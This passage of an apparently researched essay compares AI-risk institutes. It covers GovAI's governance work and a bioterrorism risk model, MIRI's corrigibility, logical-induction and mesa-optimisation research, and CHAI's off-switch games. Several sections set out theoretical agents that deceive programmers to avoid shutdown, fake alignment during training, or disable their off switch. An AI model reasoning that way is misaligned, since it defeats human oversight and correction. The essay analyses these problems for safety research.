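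"Frontier AI" soon became an official term, and the governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 used it in their joint declaration. This is limited evidence of the paper's influence, because the phrase was already spreading through the industry. Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month that the paper's summary appeared on GovAI's site. People from CSER and CLTR also co-wrote the paper, so it was not solely the work of an AI-only institute.

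Since then, much of GovAI's research has been about how companies manage risk. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI researchers wrote a rubric for grading safety frameworks and studied safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries already use them. In 2025 the team examined how outside reviewers could check that a company follows its own framework, and raised concerns about policies that let a company relax its safeguards once a competitor releases a comparable model. *Racing to the Precipice* had predicted this sort of behaviour twelve years earlier, but the 2025 work is about clauses in actual policies.

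GovAI has also worked on AI agents. In January 2025, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed "agent infrastructure", which means shared systems outside an agent that affect how it interacts with others. Aligning an agent with its user doesn't assure other people that anyone will be held responsible if the user tells it to break the law. Chan and colleagues suggested linking agents to identifiable people through existing login systems such as OpenID. Other infrastructure would shape how agents interact with one another, or detect and repair the harm they cause.

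GovAI's 2025 publications also include work on subjects other than catastrophe, such as estimates of how many of a firm's tasks language models could affect, and a comparison showing that a data centre costs about the same to build in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. In a randomised trial of legal work, AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent on most tasks. An institute that studies only AI can still cover law, economics and defence, because AI affects all of them. In November 2026 the summaries on GovAI's home page included one on autonomous drones and one on a survey of how 185 officials use AI at work.

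### From a test result to a death toll

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a test finds that a model enables an extra tenth of science graduates to make an influenza virus, it is not obvious how much likelier an epidemic has become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) offers a way to work this out for one kind of attack, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic.

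The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*.

*A* is the number of people in a group who could afford the equipment. *L* is the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and *O* is the share of them who would still succeed in the real world, where suppliers and police may stop them. *R* is the share who would try in a given year. *E* is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

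Righetti then supposes that an AI system passes two thresholds. In a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. The scale comes from a RAND study in which teams using only the internet averaged 3.5. The table gives Righetti's central estimates before and after. The last row is the product of the others.

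| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who could afford it (*A*) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory (*L*) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also succeed outside it (*O*) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million (*R*) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected releases per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.001 → 0.010 |

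Righetti puts *E* at 20 per cent throughout, which gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16 per cent before and 1.1 per cent after. Righetti's own figures, 0.15 and 1.0 per cent, are slightly lower because they come from simulations that draw each number from a range. With *D* at about 2.5 million, expected deaths in the simulations are 2,000 a year before and 14,000 after. The extra 12,000 deaths amount to a loss of about $100 billion at the value the US government places on a life.

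In the table, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the expected releases without AI help, even though they are by far the smallest group. With AI help, science graduates account for about 60 per cent. AI help increases the number of people able to carry out an attack elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the people it enables belong to groups in which very few would want to try.

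In the row for *R*, Righetti assumes that people without PhDs become twice as likely to try once they know that AI makes success more likely. If that row stayed the same, the central estimates would give a yearly risk of about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1, so this assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase. It is plausible, but a laboratory trial cannot test it, and Righetti lists radicalisation rates among the areas where the evidence is weakest. The row for *O* has smaller problems. Righetti's tables label it as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, although the formula treats it as a success rate, and the summary gives 33 per cent where the main text gives 26. Using 33 would raise the later risk to about 1.4 per cent.

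Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90 per cent ranges for the yearly risk of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before and 0.15 to 13 per cent after. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined median rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent for the yearly risk, and from 2,000 to 8,000 for deaths a year. The six experts alone went from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti's. All of them had read a draft first, which probably pulled their answers towards it. Expert forecasts about AI also deserve some caution, because experts in a related survey did not expect certain biological capabilities until after 2030, and GovAI reports that language models had already reached them.

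The exercise is still useful because people who disagree about the risk can use it to find which number they disagree about. Righetti concluded from it that crossing the thresholds would justify specific safeguards, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, but that the expected deaths would still have to be weighed against natural pandemics and other public health problems in setting priorities.

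Only a small part of the model is about AI. Most of its inputs concern virology, terrorism, policing and the history of epidemics, and had to come from outside GovAI's usual field. Righetti interviewed virologists and security specialists, drew on a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, and paid the expert reviewers $1,000 each. To estimate how long an attacker would keep trying, Righetti looked at past terrorist plots, then checked the pattern against studies of diets and gym membership. The model also builds on a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson of FHI's biosecurity team, and Righetti used to work at FHI.

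Work on AI risk therefore does sometimes need knowledge of other hazards, as the breadth hypothesis holds, but that doesn't mean one institute has to study them all. GovAI hired someone who knew the subject and paid outside experts for the rest. This was easier because FHI and RAND had already done some of the work. Without multi-hazard institutes, an AI-only institute would have had less existing work to use. GovAI now plans similar models of attacks on the electrical grid, cybercrime and chemical weapons, and will need different outside experts for each. John Halstead has taken over the team from Righetti, who has moved to more practical biosecurity work. Halstead co-wrote a 2017 report on existential risk and diplomacy with FHI researchers.

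### The EU Code of Practice

GovAI contributed most directly to rule-making through the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet those duties. Anderljung was one of thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code.

The final Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, contains much of what *Frontier AI Regulation* had recommended two years earlier. Companies that sign it must write a safety framework, assess severe risks before releasing a model, monitor the model afterwards and report serious incidents. They must also get independent outside evaluation unless, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Code does not include licensing, the most contentious option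 in the 2023 paper.

Not all of this is due to GovAI. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, already required companies to evaluate such models and report serious incidents, and about a thousand people took part in drafting the Code. The vice-chair's post shows that European officials trusted a member of GovAI's staff to help write the rules, but it does not show which rules would have been different without him. Even so, the post was much closer to an actual decision than Boris Johnson's quotation of Ord, FHI's most prominent moment in politics.

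### Growth, and what caused it

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, including visitors, up from about 30 a year earlier. FHI had about the same number at its peak, across all its subjects. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17. Its spending almost doubled, to $11.9 million, which is roughly twice what FHI's main funders gave it between 2005 and 2016. About 60 per cent went on staff costs. GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025, and some of the remaining money went on fitting out its new office there.

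GovAI's main training programme, a three-month fellowship, attracted 670 applications in 2023, 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. GovAI's annual report puts the number of fellows in 2025 at 74 in the director's introduction and 81 in the section on training. The figure of 81 is probably right, because it matches the stated increase of 125 per cent from 36 the year before. Either way, GovAI accepted fewer than one applicant in 200. About 60 per cent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Some have gone to RAND, the Future of Life Institute and CLTR, so an AI-only institute is now training staff for institutes that study many catastrophic risks.

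The timing suggests that this growth came mainly from demand rather than from the split. Applications rose 27-fold in two years, long after GovAI had left Oxford. Over the same period governments began to regulate AI, companies adopted safety frameworks that they needed help to write, and donors had more reason to fund the work. A governance team inside a multi-hazard institute would have met the same rise in interest, but at FHI, Oxford's hiring freeze would have kept it from taking on enough people to respond. GovAI probably needed independence from the university to grow, but the case that it also needed to separate from the study of other hazards is much weaker.

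At FHI, the team wrote about what might matter in decades, for an audience that mostly did not yet exist, but since 2023 it has written largely for officials and companies that have to make decisions within months. People usually consider this shift a gain, and it is one if measured by how many decisions the work changes. But the 2018 agenda and Ding's report came from a period when nobody was asking for advice, and an institute that spends its time answering requests may find it harder to produce similar work.

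### Closeness to AI companies

GovAI advises AI companies on their safety frameworks and also studies how good those frameworks are. Former fellows work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Dafoe left for DeepMind. *Frontier AI Regulation* had several authors who worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or Microsoft when they wrote it. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in a reply that the paper's licensing proposals would concentrate power in a few companies. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow protect those companies from competitors, regardless of intent.

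GovAI lists no AI company among its funders for 2025. It names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and a number of small donors. However, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main sources of money for the first two, were both early investors in Anthropic. GovAI's board includes Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who showed they were willing to confront an AI company when, as directors of OpenAI, they voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

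There is also a practical case for staying close to AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which GovAI researchers co-wrote, finds that even the best outside assessments of these companies use too little non-public information compared with audits in established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. Auditors can carry out the higher levels only if a company cooperates or a law compels it to.

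The best way to check GovAI's independence is to read what its staff publish about the companies they advise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes what changed when Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in 2026. The old version committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short. The article links to GovAI's policy on conflicts of interest. However, GovAI gives much of its advice to companies in private, so outsiders cannot tell how critical that advice is or whether anyone follows it.

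## Machine Intelligence Research Institute (AI only)

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the AI-only institutes. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's account of its history (2024), the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong once he looked into the problem, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment. Bostrom later gave the same objection its best-known form, the orthogonality thesis.

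MIRI's work was sometimes broader than its remit. From about 2006 to 2012 its staff mainly tried to build communities interested in existential risk and in clear reasoning in general. They co-hosted the Singularity Summit conference series and gave early support to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. They also wrote at length about alignment when hardly anyone else did. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy knew of detailed public writing on the problem dating back to 2001, four years before FHI opened.

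In 2013 the institute took its present name and turned to full-time technical research. In a programme called agent foundations, its researchers tried to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker should behave, hoping that engineers could later build powerful AI on principles they understood.

### An agent and its off switch

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked whether anyone could design a powerful system without the motive to resist shutdown that instrumental convergence predicts. They defined a corrigible system as one that accepts correction, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and makes sure that any new system it builds is also corrigible.

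"Corrigibility" studies a toy case in which an AI agent has a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises expected utility, which means it scores every outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total. The obvious design gives the agent one set of scores for normal operation and another, which rewards shutting down, for when the programmers press the button.

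Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 50 per cent. The agent can leave them alone, deceive them so that the probability falls to 10 per cent, or alarm them so that it rises to 90 per cent. Deceiving or alarming them takes effort, which lowers the value of normal operation to 9. The table gives the agent's expected utility for three possible values of shutting down when told to.

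| Value of shutdown | Leave them alone | Deceive them | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent deceives people to avoid shutdown if shutdown is worth too little to it, and tries to bring shutdown about if it is worth too much. An agent that wants to be shut down but cannot reach the button may do harm on purpose so that someone else presses it. Soares and colleagues proved both results for any trick of this kind. In the example, the agent leaves people alone if shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range shrinks towards 10 as the agent loses less by using the tricks. The right value also changes as the agent works. If it wins a lottery, normal operation becomes worth more and it again has a reason to resist shutdown.

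Stuart Armstrong of FHI, one of the paper's four authors, had devised a technique called utility indifference to keep the two sides level. In the paper's version, the agent receives a correction whenever someone presses the button:

correction = (expected utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if someone does).

The programmers recalculate this for each action the agent might take, so it always expects to do equally well whether or not they press the button. The agent will shut down when told to, and it will not give up any of its ordinary goal to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will.

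That certainty causes two failures. For example, an agent might be writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, however disastrous a runaway machine would be, because it plans as if no one will press the button.

The other failure involves a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. But suppose the agent first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It has arranged its own shutdown to avoid bad news. A more powerful agent might take wild gambles and plan to cause its own shutdown whenever they failed.

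Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder to them, because an agent that ignores the button until someone presses it will not spend effort on keeping it working. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids the machinery failure but makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad bets. They were also wary of penalties for deception, since an agent with a motive to deceive would look for methods the penalty did not cover. They doubted that making an agent uncertain about its goal would be enough, and MIRI and CHAI later disagreed about this.

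"Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues, does not solve the shutdown problem, as it acknowledges, but it states the problem precisely enough for others to test solutions against it. Orseau and Armstrong did so a year later for learning agents, and philosophers still work on the problem in roughly this form. The proofs apply to an agent with an explicit utility function, which developers do not write for a language model, so they provide little direct evidence about how today's systems will behave. The credit does not belong entirely to an AI-only institute, since FHI also lists the paper among its publications.

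### A market in mathematical claims

MIRI's most substantial mathematical work concerns uncertainty about logic. Standard probability theory describes uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin will land, but assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, such a reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. People and computers need time to work such things out, and they need sensible estimates in the meantime. An AI that reasons about other programs or about itself will constantly need such estimates.

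*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) trethe reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. Each day a slow but reliable process proves a few more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices.

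A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Its possible gains and losses come from valuing its shares each day in every way still consistent with what the process has proved. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to compute its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

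Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process proves the statement on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares that are now worth $10. The trader then gains 50 cents every day, so its profit grows without limit even though it never risked more than $5. A reasoner that meets the criterion cannot keep making this mistake.

A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. If the process proves that at least one of two statements holds, and the prices are 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares in each cost $5 in total and will be worth at least $10. Prices therefore have to reflect logical connections between statements as well as individual facts.

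Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the criterion, and that many desirable properties of reasoning follow from it. Such a program learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a very distant digit of pi is a 7, if it has no quick way to calculate the digit. It learns to predict whole families of theorems long before anyone proves them. It also has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), gives the intuition that any pattern an efficient method can find would let some trader profit until prices reflected it.

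Self-reference normally causes trouble for such a system. For example, a statement might be true only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it below that price and sell it at or above that price, so no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees a price at which buying and selling balance.

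The result contributed much less to alignment. The program is far too slow to use, and no one can calculate in general how long it takes to reach good estimates. It has no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about, and it has no goals, so it doesn't show how to give an AI the right ones. It is also not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. MIRI's researchers thought such questions mattered for decision-making, because an agent that runs a fixed program has to consider what would happen if that program chose differently. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that their method would inspire practical ones, as earlier theories of ideal prediction had done. The Future of Life Institute, which covers many risks, helped fund the work.

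### What a sceptical funder found

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to judge whether this programme was worth supporting. MIRI submitted five recent results, including logical induction, which it had not yet written up. Four technical advisers took part, including Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member who had earlier worked at FHI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

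Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive, although one paper, on programs that reason about programs like themselves, earned praise. Open Philanthropy compared the five results, taken together, to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

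The review was unusually thorough but did not cover a fair sample of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection of results that favoured newer staff's work, so that it could judge what further hires might add. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction, which MIRI considered its best result, and they had to rely on a presentation. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work. That may well have been true, but it is very hard for anyone to tell whether research is good if the institute producing it expects experts to misjudge it.

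Open Philanthropy said it still made a grant because few people were qualified to judge the work, and because MIRI had helped to define the alignment problem and inspired other researchers. The grant was nevertheless the largest MIRI had received (MIRI 2016). Open Philanthropy later made more grants, partly because the finished paper on logical induction impressed a reviewer. The grant pages *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* record $3.75 million over three years and $2.65 million over two.

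### Goals that nobody chose

*Corrigibility* assumes that programmers write the agent's goal. In machine learning, they instead write a training objective, and an algorithm adjusts the system until it scores well on that objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if this process produces a system that makes plans to pursue its own goal. They called such a system a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", because its planning happens one level below the training algorithm's search.

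Hubinger and colleagues divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the training objective match what the programmers want. Inner alignment means making the trained system's goal match the training objective. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score will be the same either way. The difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red.

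In the most worrying case, deceptive alignment, the system understands the training objective and pursues it during training so that its real goal won't be changed. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the programmers can alter it only after the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal and it never goes there again, so it gets one visit. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it gets three visits, so an agent with the wrong goal does best by behaving well in training.

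Deceptive alignment requires a system to care about what happens after its next update, know roughly what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. The paper shows that deception would make sense under these conditions, but not how often training would create them. It also assumes that a system with a dangerous goal searches explicitly for ways to achieve it, and Hubinger and colleagues admitted that this assumption needed more study. Deceptive alignment was only a hypothesis in 2019. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since looked for it in language models, and Hubinger moved to Anthropic to work on it.

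Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI and had earlier interned at OpenAI, where he worked with Christiano, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, was also at MIRI, which supported the research. FHI's Drexler, Armstrong and Ord commented on drafts. MIRI announced the paper in June 2019, when it was publishing very little.

### The unpublished years

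MIRI put most of its effort between 2017 and 2020 into research that outsiders could not read. The new programme sought a practical way to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train nearly all modern systems. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, because its researchers feared that some discoveries would help people build dangerous AI sooner. FHI's biosecurity researchers had the same concern about harmful information, but MIRI's secrecy left donors unable to tell whether it had valuable results or none.

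In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. Progress had also been too slow given how soon he thought powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

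Few research institutes admit failure so plainly. But because the work was private, other researchers could not check Soares's judgement or learn much from the attempt. A lack of money probably did not hold the research back. MIRI's spending rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, some of it on moving staff during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy provided $4.38 million in 2020.

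MIRI continued to publish some mathematical work. Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where all the hypotheses the reasoner can consider may be false. Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe AI with machine learning, so MIRI was still doing some work on mainstream methods.

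### From theorems to a campaign

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better research plan and did not find one it trusted. In 2023 it changed its aim. According to MIRI, its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, while the public and politicians had proved more willing to discuss extinction after the release of ChatGPT than the leaders had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

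Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive, set out the new strategy in January 2024, under which policy and communication would probably come before research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called this its new top priority, and *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) reduced the objective to shutting down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) described an extinction-scale catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments suspended such research.

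Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the priorities and added a dissent to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage and that it should produce technical evidence for regulators, scientific advisers and company leaders. She also expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

MIRI's new technical governance team does some of what Thiergart wanted. It studies how a halt could work in practice, including how countries could check that others were complying. Arms-control specialists have long asked these questions about nuclear weapons, so the change of strategy has made knowledge of nuclear risk more useful to MIRI. By late 2024 MIRI was doing much less alignment research, according to a staff member's post on the EA Forum. Its work in Washington was limited because American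 tax law restricts lobbying by charities.

The largest product of the communications effort is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose exactly what goals those systems will have. In their view, a machine much more capable than people would then pursue goals that nobody intended, using resources that people need to live. The argument combines the inner alignment problem with instrumental convergence. They propose an international ban on building such machines.

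The book became a New York Times bestseller, as *Superintelligence* had, and reviewers disagreed sharply about whether its argument justified such a confident title. The two theories behind the argument are not enough to justify that confidence. Hubinger and colleagues showed that training could produce the wrong goal, but not that it nearly always will. Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that people will get no useful chance to notice and correct a serious failure. If weaker systems fail first in ways that teach developers how to fix stronger ones, the danger is still real but the title overstates it.

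### Depth, or one set of ideas

MIRI's narrow focus brought depth. Its small staff spent years on problems that few universities would have paid them to study, and they described corrigibility and inner alignment clearly enough that others took up both. They were better at finding problems than at solving them. The advisers' 2016 warning also looks sound, since deep learning produced the powerful systems that followed, and agent foundations has contributed little to training or testing them. After 2017, MIRI responded to this risk by looking for an alternative to deep learning instead of concentrating on the systems companies were building.

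MIRI was narrow both in studying only AI and in its researchers' shared picture of the problem. The shared picture limited its work. Studying only AI did not oblige MIRI to avoid gradient descent, and the 2019 paper shows what its way of thinking could achieve when its researchers applied it to machine learning. Views at FHI were more varied, since it employed Drexler, who thought his colleagues had the wrong kind of AI in mind.

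A commenter on the strategy announcement made a similar criticism of the pessimism behind it. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them thought in similar terms, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was beyond human researchers. The commenter compared them to nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, before Einstein made rapid progress without it. Another commenter worried that MIRI would lose credibility on every subject if alignment seemed to advance in the next few years.

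The announcement, made before these comments, presents MIRI as not tied to old ideas. Bourgon recounts how often it has changed course and describes it as people with a common mission and a loose set of intuitions, who should drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. He also criticises researchers elsewhere in the field, most of whom he thinks have worked on side issues or assumed away the central difficulties.

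The record only partly supports this picture of flexibility. MIRI has changed its strategy about five times, but since 2003 the changes have concerned how to respond to the danger, while its leaders have grown steadily more pessimistic about the danger itself. In a comment on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), an employee, speaking personally, called both the agent foundations work and the book a "slam dunk". The employee added that many of the team's ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI, and that the failed research push had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. MIRI has not published enough about that research for outsiders to judge whether it was the right bet.

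## Center for Human-Compatible AI (AI only)

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the one AI-only institute among the twelve organisations that still belongs to a university. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, founded it at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. It has the same remit as MIRI and, like FHI, was set up within a university, so comparing it with FHI is one way to check whether FHI's troubles came from being in a university.

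### Professors, students and money

Open Philanthropy's founding grant was $5,555,550 over five years. In *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), it described Russell as more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. It hoped that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science. Russell thought the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later. Open Philanthropy saw only an even chance that the centre would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation two years after the grant.

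CHAI's professors supervise doctoral students, who do much of the research and leave when they graduate. The founding group included a psychologist, four professors at Cornell and Michigan, and the Berkeley computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. Members follow their own interests, and many work on subjects other than catastrophic risk. This makes the centre's size hard to measure, which may be why estimates differ so much.

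Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records the largest later grant, $11,955,246 over five years for research and student training. The five years ended around the start of 2026. In 2025 alone, GovAI spent about as much as the whole grant.

Open Philanthropy also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate non-profit, to support CHAI. The non-profit used some of this to hire machine learning researchers itself. A similar arrangement might have helped FHI, which had lost a grant partly because Oxford's rules made it hard to pay outside software engineers. CHAI's founders were also more secure than FHI's staff because they already held senior posts in their field. An AI-only remit makes that easier, since computer science departments already study AI but no ordinary department studies every threat to humanity.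 CHAI's survival suggests that a university can house this kind of research if the subject fits the department.

### A goal that only the human knows

Russell's answer to the alignment problem is to build machines that know they are uncertain about what people want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the three principles of this approach: the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially unsure what they are, and it learns about them mainly from how people behave.

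*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. It learns to help the human get what they want, rather than to want the same things itself. For example, if it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it learns to make coffee for that person.

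Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the human and a staple 0.49. Two paperclips are worth 1.02, slightly more than one of each. But a robot that sees two paperclips may conclude that the human strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50.

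The paper appeared in June 2016, two months before the founding grant, so CHAI cannot take credit for the original idea. Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied a digital assistant that infers a user's hidden goal, but they treated the user as part of the environment, so their model did not allow the user to teach the assistant.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same approach to the shutdown problem that Soares and colleagues had posed. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass the human; propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

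Suppose the robot estimates that its action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A human who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The robot doesn't need a special reward for accepting shutdown, because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good.

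People make mistakes, however. If the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This falls to 1, the value of acting at once, when *e* is about 0.46. The original paper assumed that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any pattern of errors and any belief the robot might hold. The table repeats the calculation for more confident robots.

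| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure will ignore a human who is wrong one time in twenty. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. This loss of usefulness is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

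The result also depends on what the human and the robot each know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each has only part of the relevant information, the robot may have reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, the robot might know that an action is safe when the human, lacking that information, would stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

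### When the machine has learned enough

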